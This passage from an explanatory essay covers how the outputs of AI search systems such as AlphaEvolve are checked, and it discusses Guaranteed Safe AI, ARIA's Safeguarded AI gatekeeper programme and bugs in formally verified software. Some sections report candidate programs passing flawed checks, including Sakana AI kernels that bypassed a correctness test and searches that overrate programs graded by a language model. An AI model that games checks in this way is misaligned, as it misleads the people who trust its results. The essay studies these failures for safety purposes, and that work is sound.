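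AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks in a program used to train Google's Gemini models. The way they are divided affects the speed but not the mathematical operation. The program became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

### Tests on samples and exhaustive evaluation

When the evolved code does affect the result, the strength of the guarantee depends on the check. Testing a sample of inputs gives the weakest guarantee. For example, AlphaEvolve edited low-level code for attention, a central calculation in language models, and compared each version with the original on random inputs. The edits made the attention calculation 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster.

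Random tests can easily miss a rare error. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a simple program that computes absolute values can give a wrong answer for exactly one input, −2,147,483,648, because the positive number is too large to store. A million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that input. In the attention project, human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

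Exhaustive evaluation tries every case. A computer can check all 4.3 billion inputs of the absolute-value program in seconds. But a program with two 32-bit inputs has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ combinations, which would take almost 600 years to check at a billion per second.

Many mathematical objects are small enough to check in full. One example is an arrangement of balls for the kissing-number problem, which is to find the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. If each ball has a radius of 1, the outer balls' centres must be exactly 2 from the central ball's centre and at least 2 from each other. A checker has to calculate 593 distances to the central ball's centre and 175,528 distances between pairs of outer centres. It needs exact arithmetic,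 since rounding could hide a tiny overlap. The check proves that 593 balls fit, but doesn't rule out a larger arrangement.

### Checking an algebraic identity

An algebraic identity can cover infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. Multiplying the complex numbers $a+bi$ and $c+di$ normally takes four multiplications, to find $ac$, $bd$, $ad$ and $bc$. Three are enough, because the last two products are needed only as a sum, and

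$$ad+bc=(a+b)(c+d)-ac-bd .$$

Expanding the right side gives the left side, so the method works for all numbers.

The same kind of check applies to AlphaEvolve's best-known result. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the usual method and 49 by a method that Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48, using complex numbers. Each of the 48 steps multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, then adds multiples of the product to the entries of the result. If $u_{ri}$, $v_{rj}$ and $w_{rk}$ are the weights in step $r$, the method is correct if

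$$\sum_{r=1}^{48}u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk}=T_{ijk}\qquad\text{for } i,j,k=1,\dots,16 .$$

Here $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if entry $i$ of the first matrix times entry $j$ of the second belongs in entry $k$ of the result, and 0 otherwise. There is one equation for each choice of $i$, $j$ and $k$, which makes 4,096 in total. AlphaEvolve's programs searched for the weights with approximate numerical methods. The evaluation then rounded the weights to multiples of one half, which allowed an exact check.

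The method also works if each entry is itself a block of numbers, so applying it repeatedly increases the savings. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. But using fewer multiplications doesn't guarantee that it will run faster on a computer, since additions and moving data also take time.

Checking an identity proves it only for the arithmetic used in the check. Novikov and colleagues mention an earlier method with only 47 multiplications that works in arithmetic with two numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, $(a+b)^2=a^2+b^2$, because the term $2ab$ vanishes. A checker that used this arithmetic would accept formulas that are wrong for ordinary numbers.

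### Equivalence checks and formal proofs

An equivalence checker compares an optimised program or circuit with the original by combining the two and searching for an input that makes their outputs differ. If a solver proves that no such input exists, the two versions are equivalent. The solver can often prove this without trying every input.

For example, a program might find the remainder of $x$ divided by 8 by keeping only the last three binary digits of $x$, which is faster than dividing. This is correct if $x$ can't be negative. But for $x=-1$, many programming languages give a remainder of −1, while the last three digits give 7. An equivalence checker would find this counterexample unless it was restricted to non-negative $x$.

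AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips. Any such change had to pass a check that the circuit still functioned correctly, and the chip's designers confirmed that this one was correct. Another program in the design process had found the same improvement independently.

A formal proof can cover much more general claims. In a proof language such as Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every logical step. If the kernel accepts a proof, readers don't have to check the argument themselves, but they still need to check that the formal statement matches the original claim in words.

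The difference can be subtle. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Someone who used natural numbers for the two power generators' outputs might express the demand constraint as

$$p_1+p_2-100=0 .$$

This formula holds for any total up to 100 MW, so the kernel would accept a correct proof that switching off both generators satisfies it.

### When a wrong candidate passes

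A flawed checker becomes more of a problem as the search tries more candidates. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right one and one in 1,000 wrong ones. From a million candidates, it accepts 100 right ones and about 1,000 wrong ones, so more than 90% of the accepted candidates are wrong. Evolutionary search can make this worse because it builds new candidates from accepted ones.

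Some flaws come from checking too few points. If a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, an evaluation might test it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ is zero at all these points and negative everywhere else in the range, so it passes.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to rewrite CUDA kernels, which are small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users tested the kernels and found that some of the results were false. Sakana acknowledged that a flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels bypass the correctness check.

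AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade properties that are hard to express as a formula, such as the simplicity of a program. These grades can guide a search, but a language model isn't a sound checker, and a long search may find programs that the model grades too highly. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argues that a proof kernel is much harder to cheat because it requires programs to be correct in all cases, not just the test cases. A model could still exploit a faulty specification, such as the one with the Lean subtraction.

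### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying this approach to AI systems in general. Checking an output on its own is often not enough, because whether an email or a medical recommendation causes harm depends on what happens afterwards. Their proposal therefore has three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
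- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One form of the guarantee is

$$\Pr\nolimits_m(\text{the system violates the specification})\le r\qquad\text{for every }m\in\mathcal M,$$

where $\mathcal M$ is a set of possible world models and $r$ is the acceptable risk. Using a set is helpful when nobody can say how likely each model is. The guarantee doesn't depend on how someone trained the AI system or on whether anyone understands its inner workings.

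Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider at least level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are different kinds of testing. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold in the world model, and a level 10 verifier also gives a proof short enough for people to read.

World models range from none at all to learned simulators to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. People are particularly hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. For example, a model might assume that a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. After five seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 10 metres, and the verifier would have to prove that a car is safe for every possible path. This avoids predicting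 the pedestrian's intentions but can make the car very cautious.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't rule out serious failures that the testers missed. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

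Proofs are also easier to check than to find. A powerful AI system could search for a proof, and a program of a few hundred lines could check it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect progress in AI to make verification easier. That progress would help less with the other two parts of the proposal, because a proof checker cannot confirm that a world model is accurate or that a specification describes what people want.

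### The dispute over world models and specifications

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. The engineers behind the Perseverance Mars lander used a verification tool to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but this didn't prove that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, according to an analysis that Dickson cites.

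He considers biological threats even harder to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while the human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

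Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, then a system that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

An operator who dispatches power every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the probability of a safe year is at least 90%, but if $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000, that lower bound falls to 35%. The result therefore depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, which engineers might be able to estimate for a power grid but would struggle to for an AI system that deals with the whole economy.

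Dalrymple and colleagues' second reply is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't solve the practical problem, because a system could plan successfully using knowledge that people can't read, while the proposal needs a world model that people can trust. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity.

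They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise and monitor, but they can still be false.

Writing the specification is a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and that harmful advice would be difficult to define formally. A simpler substitute may work in ordinary situations and fail once a powerful system optimises for it. They respond that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the AI system should do. AI systems could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict.

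Narrower specifications are much easier to check. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he criticises the impossible task of proving arbitrary DNA safe, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues' example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A checker for a fixed list of pathogens doesn't need to simulate a human body, but it can't recognise a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against a general guarantee of harmlessness than against these limited ones.

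The hardest cases involve how people think and react. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a supporter of the proposal, presents the approach as suitable for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. In the discussion of that reply, a critic asks how anyone could define a set of psychological reactions that is certain to include the real ones. A limit on walking speed was enough in the pedestrian example, but there is no comparable limit on how people might react to a persuasive message.

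In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI tools to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He argues that building only such tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test some of these ideas in practice. Its programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within limits the gatekeeper can verify. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one cyber-physical system, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. Possible uses included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

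Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would help create an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He thought such an agreement would be realistic if the technology could be ready within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine-learning part. Up to five teams received funding to prepare proposals, but ARIA cancelled the second phase in November 2025 before choosing a winner. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities ARIA had meant to fund would soon appear anyway.

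ARIA later also dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan was to demonstrate a safer way of providing powerful AI than through general-purpose chat services. The plan was based on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Projects from the first phase, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could continue to their planned end.

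In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. The first is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into verification tools. The second is the reduced likelihood of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The tools should let many AI agents write software and prove it correct. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs used to require too much human work for large systems, and she expects AI to reduce that work. People would still have to review the specifications and assumptions, because a proof is useful only if these are right.

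According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams can now apply to build security software with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team tries to break into each system. Cyber-physical uses remain a later aim, and the revised thesis still lists dispatching energy systems as a possible application.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase before the main work began, citing the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not a negative technical result. The change of direction is therefore not evidence that the original method failed. But because of the cancellations, the programme did not run its planned large-scale test of the method in a cyber-physical system.

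## Where the guarantees stop

The proofs behind all these methods apply to a model of the problem, which may not match the world. Suppose the demand figure in the model is 100 MW, and a method returns the optimal dispatch (80, 20). If customers actually need 104 MW, 4 MW goes unserved. If demand really is 100 MW but wear has reduced the first generator's capacity to 75 MW, 5 MW goes unserved. In both cases the dispatch is feasible in the model, and its certificate of optimality is valid there. Engineers can estimate the errors from rounding or from stopping an iteration early, but nothing in the calculation shows that the demand figure is wrong.

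### Planning for a range of data

One remedy is a robust constraint, which must hold for every value in a chosen range, the uncertainty set. Suppose demand may be anywhere from 96 to 104 MW, the first generator's capacity may be anywhere from 75 to 80 MW, and a battery can absorb any surplus. The constraints become

$$p_1+p_2\ge d\;\;\text{for all }d\in[96,104],\qquad 0\le p_1\le c\;\;\text{for all }c\in[75,80],\qquad 0\le p_2\le 60 .$$

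Only the worst values matter here, so the first two constraints reduce to $p_1+p_2\ge104$ and $p_1\le75$. These are ordinary linear constraints, which an output layer such as Πnet can enforce. The cheapest robust dispatch is (75, 29), which costs 2,370 dollars an hour, about 8% more than (80, 20).

The uncertainty set is an assumption, and the robust dispatch can fail when demand falls outside it. At a demand of 107 MW, the dispatch is 3 MW short. A wider set covers more cases but costs more, and it can leave no feasible answer. For example, if demand might reach 140 MW while the first generator's capacity falls to 75 MW, the two generators can supply only 135 MW. Past data help to choose the range, but they may not include a storm that cuts off the first generator completely.

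Runtime monitoring compares the model with measurements while the system operates. A meter could reveal the 4 MW shortfall within seconds. If the second generator can raise its output by 2 MW a minute, it closes the gap in two minutes, though some customers may lose power before then. Monitoring therefore needs a quantity that someone can measure in time and an action that can still change the outcome. Zhao and colleagues add that the fallback needs its own proof, and that warning signs such as a rising number of interventions are not certificates. A faulty meter can also give the optimiser and the monitor the same wrong reading. Newcomb and Ochoa, whose review includes runtime verification, list limited real-world validation among the persistent gaps.

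### What the specification leaves out

Accurate data don't help if the specification omits something that matters. RAND, an American research organisation, warns in an article that an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. This could happen without any error in the optimisation.

Suppose a district has 1,000 older homes that each need 5 kW of heating on a cold night and 1,000 newer homes that each need 2 kW. Only 4 MW is available, and the operator maximises the number of warm homes. The optimal plan heats all the newer homes and 400 of the older ones, so all 600 cold homes are older ones. The operator used the number of warm homes as a proxy for the residents' welfare, but it doesn't measure how the hardship is distributed.

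The operator could add a constraint that both groups must have the same number of warm homes. The best plan then heats 571 homes in each group, or 1,142 in total instead of 1,400. The people affected should decide whether that is better, and they might prefer to take turns. The optimiser can calculate how each rule changes the total, but someone still has to think of the rule. Optimisation also makes omissions more serious, because the cheapest plan often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, so an optimiser is likely to break an unwritten rule if doing so saves money.

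A specification can also describe a harmful aim accurately. Suppose one company owns both generators, and the grid operator pays every supplier the price of the most expensive power it needs. The only other supplier is an emergency plant that charges 100 dollars per MWh. With both generators fully available, the price is 30 dollars per MWh, and the company takes in 3,000 dollars an hour and spends 2,200. If the company falsely reports that its second generator can produce only 19 MW, the operator must buy the last megawatt from the emergency plant. This raises the price of all the power to 100 dollars per MWh and the company's profit from 800 to 7,730 dollars an hour.

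An exact solver that maximises the company's profit could find this plan and prove it is the most profitable. A better optimiser would make the scheme more profitable. The remedies are market rules, inspections and penalties, which depend on someone detecting the false report. In RAND's article, the economist Ismael Arciniegas Rueda cites the energy company Enron and California's rolling blackouts as examples of what happens when regulation falls short.

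### When no answer is feasible

At a demand of 150 MW, the two generators have no feasible dispatch, because their limits add up to only 140 MW. For any infeasible linear program, a similar weighted sum of the constraints gives a contradiction that a simple program can check. A method should report the contradiction instead of returning numbers that look like an ordinary answer.

In some applications, the method can stop there. A delivery company can tell a customer that it has no van free. A grid operator has to do something, because a lasting shortage can cause an uncontrolled blackout. The usual remedy is to decide in advance which constraints may give way. If $s$ is the unserved demand and $M$ is a penalty per MWh, the problem becomes

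$$\min\;20p_1+30p_2+Ms\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_1+p_2+s=150,\quad 0\le p_1\le80,\quad 0\le p_2\le60,\quad s\ge0 .$$

$M$ has to be above 30, like the training penalty for the two generators. The answer is then (80, 60) with 10 MW unserved. The operator can avoid choosing $M$ by solving two problems in turn, first minimising the unserved demand and then minimising the cost without increasing the unserved demand.

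This does not specify who loses power. The model treats a hospital and a car park the same unless someone gives them different priorities. The new problem also has a feasible answer at every non-negative demand, so 100% feasibility no longer means that everyone had electricity. The method needs to report $s$ separately and alert the operator whenever it is above zero.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A guarantee that covers every output of the learned component still holds on unfamiliar inputs if its assumptions do, but the quality of the answers may drop. Suppose a network was trained only on demands between 90 and 110 MW, and demand falls to 60 MW on a holiday. An output layer can still keep the dispatch feasible, but the network might output (0, 60), which costs 1,800 dollars an hour, when (60, 0) costs 1,200. That is 50% above the optimum, whereas at 100 MW even the worst feasible dispatch costs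 only 18% more than the optimum for that demand.

The consequences depend on the type of guarantee.

| Method | What still holds | What may get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | The constraints | The cost of the answer |
| Learned branching rule | The answer is optimal if the search finishes | The running time |
| Duality gap test with a solver as fallback | The gap is within the tolerance | How often the solver has to run |
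| Ski rental with a forecast | The robustness bound | The cost, up to that bound |
| Statistical guarantee | Possibly nothing | The failure rate |

A statistical guarantee, such as that of conformal prediction, can lapse when new data differ from the data it was based on. Suppose an operator has recorded the demand forecast's error on 99 days and keeps a reserve equal to the fifth-largest error, which is 4 MW. If the next day is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that every order of the 100 days is equally likely, the reserve is enough with at least 95% probability. If a heatwave raises the errors to 8 MW, that condition no longer holds, and the reserve could fall short every day. Zhao and colleagues note that some versions of conformal prediction allow data that are not exchangeable, but with a weaker guarantee.

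Even with a valid 95% guarantee, the reserve may fail when it is needed most. If one day in 20 is extremely hot, the reserve could fall short on exactly those days and still be sufficient on the other 95%. The guarantee also limits how often the reserve fails, but not how much harm each failure does. RAND's article similarly warns that an AI system might make erratic decisions during natural disasters and other emergencies because its training data contained few such cases.

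A program can try to recognise unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a classical solver, but it may miss an input that looks ordinary and still leads to a bad answer. Where a duality gap is available, it is a better trigger for switching to the classical solver, because it measures the quality of the answer directly.

### Good components in a poor system

Many systems use several optimisers in sequence, and guarantees for the parts don't automatically give a guarantee for the whole. Suppose one program chooses which of two power stations to start, minimising the start-up cost, and a second program runs the chosen station to supply 50 MW for ten hours, minimising the fuel cost. Even if both programs find their minimum, the total cost can be higher than necessary, because the station that costs less to start may need more expensive fuel.

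| | Start-up cost | Fuel cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station A | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Station B | $900 | $30,000 | $30,900 |

The first program chooses station B, which has the lowest start-up cost. The second program then finds the cheapest way to run station B. Each program solves its own problem optimally, but the total cost is 2.8 times the lowest possible.

Zhao and colleagues give three sets of conditions under which guarantees do combine. The first applies when the components' costs add up. Suppose each component $i$ costs at most $a_i$ times the optimum of the problem it receives, whatever the earlier components did. If the optimum for the whole system is at least $\beta$ times the sum of the components' optima, then

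$$\frac{\text{cost of the system}}{\text{optimum for the system}}\le\frac{\max_i a_i}{\beta},$$

where the cost is an average if the components make random choices. In the example, both $a_i$ are 1. The components' optima add up to 30,900 dollars, and the optimum for the system is 11,000, so $\beta$ is about 0.36 and the bound is 2.8. Better components couldn't improve this. The first program would need to consider the fuel cost as well.

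The second set of conditions is for chains in which only the last component's cost counts, while earlier components determine the problem it has to solve. Suppose the optimum of each problem is at most $d_i$ times the optimum of the one before. If the last of $m$ components is within a factor $r_m$ of its own optimum, its cost is at most

$$r_m\,d_1d_2\cdots d_{m-1}$$

times the optimum of the first problem. For example, if the last component is within 10% of its optimum and two earlier steps can raise the optimum by factors of 2 and 1.5, the final cost can be 3.3 times the original optimum. The earlier components' own ratios don't appear in the formula, so a perfect score for each of them doesn't establish that $d_1$ and $d_2$ are small.

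The third condition limits how errors spread. If the first component's output is wrong by at most $g$, and the ideal input to the second changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in that output, the second component's input is wrong by at most

$$L\,g+\eta_{\text{own}},$$

where $\eta_{\text{own}}$ is any further error added between the two. Suppose a temperature forecast is wrong by up to 1 degree, each degree changes demand by at most 3 MW, and the demand formula adds an error of up to 2 MW. The demand forecast is then wrong by at most 5 MW. But no such $L$ exists if the first component makes a yes-or-no decision. A program that starts a power station when forecast demand reaches 80 MW can change its decision because of an error of 0.1 MW.

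Safety filters can also conflict, even when each is correct for its own part of a system. Suppose a water tank drains into a second tank below it. The upper tank's filter requires it to drain half a unit to allow for a faulty valve, but the lower tank is full and its filter forbids any inflow, so no action satisfies both filters.

A single optimiser or filter for the whole system would avoid these conflicts, but engineers often split a system because the joint problem is too large or because the parts belong to different companies. Zhao and colleagues list a fuller theory of composition among the field's open problems.

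### Decisions that change later data

A method's decisions can also change the data it receives later. Suppose 1,000 drivers follow a navigation app that chooses between two roads. Road A takes 20 minutes when empty and road B takes 30, and each takes an extra minute for every 50 cars on it. The app sends everyone along the road with the shorter time in its latest data.

| Day | Latest data for A | Latest data for B | App's choice | Actual time |
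|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | A | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | B | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | A | 40 minutes |

From the third day on, the app always chooses A, and its forecast of 40 minutes is always right. Nobody drives along B, so the app gets no data showing that B is now empty and takes only 30 minutes. The app's choice is optimal according to its data, but everyone would arrive in 35 minutes if 750 drivers took A and 250 took B.

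Sending a few drivers along B would correct the figure, but the app would then send everyone there and cause another 50-minute jam. It needs a model of how travel times respond to its advice, which is a further assumption. Zhao and colleagues mention similar effects in pricing, admissions and recommendations. They point to research on feedback control and on predictions that influence the outcomes they forecast, but note that these tools don't by themselves guarantee consistency or robustness. People may also manipulate the data, like the company that misreported its generator's capacity.

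### RAND's simulated power grid

When several organisations use optimisers, each one's decisions become part of the others' optimisation problems. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates this for an electricity grid. The RAND working paper, which has not had formal peer review, adapts a 2020 model by Wang and colleagues. In the model, generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which buy power for groups of consumers, decide how much to take. All lose money when supply and demand differ.

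At each step, the simulation selects one operator at random, and that operator chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(T\,u(a)\big),$$

where $u(a)$ is the operator's payoff and a higher $T$ makes the best action more likely. Bad actions remain possible. For example, if an operator has two actions and $T$ times the difference in payoff is 5, it picks the worse one about seven times in 1,000.

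Tapia and colleagues represented AI by four advantages instead of simulating trained networks. They tested each advantage separately: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communications and a greater tendency to pick the best action. In the first case, operators with AI could choose any permitted level of power, while the others could choose only levels close to their current one. They ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

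Only the wider choice of actions caused a problem. With one or three AI users of each type, the grid's total welfare rose steadily towards its maximum. With six or more of each type, it rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell towards a much worse equilibrium. Tapia and colleagues explain that an operator with a wide choice occasionally makes a very large mistake, which the next operators may be unable to correct. Operators without AI could make only small mistakes, so they had a stabilising effect.

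Limiting the AI users to nearby actions removed the instability, but welfare settled more than 60 times as far below zero as its average with only a few unrestricted AI users. It was still much better than in the bad equilibrium. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited choice of actions might do better. They also recommend human oversight, or using AI only where a mistake can't have a disproportionate effect.

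The simulations are weak evidence about real grids. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the original model, and their version doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures. The simulations penalise imbalance between supply and demand in each operator's payoff rather than enforcing balance as a hard constraint, so they don't test methods that guarantee balance by design. They do show how a limit that each operator obeys can still be too loose for the system as a whole.

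### Bugs around verified software

Even if the mathematics is right, a guarantee depends on the software that implements it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs for bugs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three must keep copies of data consistent across several computers. None has a learned component, but their proofs depend on the same kinds of surrounding software as an optimiser's proofs do.

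| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It allowed the system to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Interface with the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for protocol errors, and found none. This is a good result for verification, because the established unverified systems they compared had many protocol bugs. They did find faults in other parts, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code but which the proofs relied on. In one case, a client could put a line break inside a request, and the server treated the text after it as a separate command. Later requests then returned the wrong values.

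A dispatch method could fail in a similar way even if the proof about its output layer is correct. Suppose the layer produces (80, 20), but the program that sends the instructions swaps the two numbers. The first generator then produces 20 MW and the second can produce only its limit of 60 MW, so the total is 80 MW, which is 20 MW less than demand.

The study covered only three research prototypes, and the searches may have missed bugs in other parts of the systems. Newer evidence mostly fits the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file smaller than 1 GB returns the original. An AI agent ran about 105 million automated tests and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime, the supporting software that every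 Lean program uses. When a program requested $2^{64}-1$ bytes of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own use, and the total wrapped around to 23. The agent also crashed lean-zip's code for opening archives, which had no specification.

In cryptography, the evidence is less reassuring. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries with formally verified parts. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in software for the messaging service Signal. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by a developer who worked on one of the libraries, agrees that bugs often appear in interface code but reports that large verified components have stayed free of bugs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) disputes how far the proofs can be trusted. It counts 16 vulnerabilities across six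 projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (starting assumptions that allow false conclusions). Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, so this paper does not independently confirm his results.

Verification can also expose errors in its own assumptions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the processor model that the proof relied on. The finished proof shows that the kernel doesn't crash, but it doesn't show that every process keeps making progress, so a program could wait for ever without violating the proof.

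Proof tools can contain errors too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a text operation in Lean whose logical definition and compiled code gave different results for the same input. Lean accepted a false proof of the theorem based on this contradiction. Lean's kernel was sound, but the proof used an option that also requires users to trust the compiler, and Lean listed this as an extra assumption. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

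Proofs can also cover less of a program than a reader expects. *Pre-QED* (2026) uses an existing test program as the specification, which saves writing a new one. The proof covers only the calls that the test program makes and only inputs smaller than 64 MB. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), researchers kept their proofs small by including extra files only when necessary, which at first hid three defects.

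A partial remedy is to list everything a proof assumes and test those assumptions separately. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) lists what its compiler proof relies on: the theorem prover, the processor following its official specification, and an unverified program that links the compiled code to other software. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that focus on the boundary between verified and unverified code. These tools could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. One of the three missed bugs could make a verification tool accept an incorrect program.
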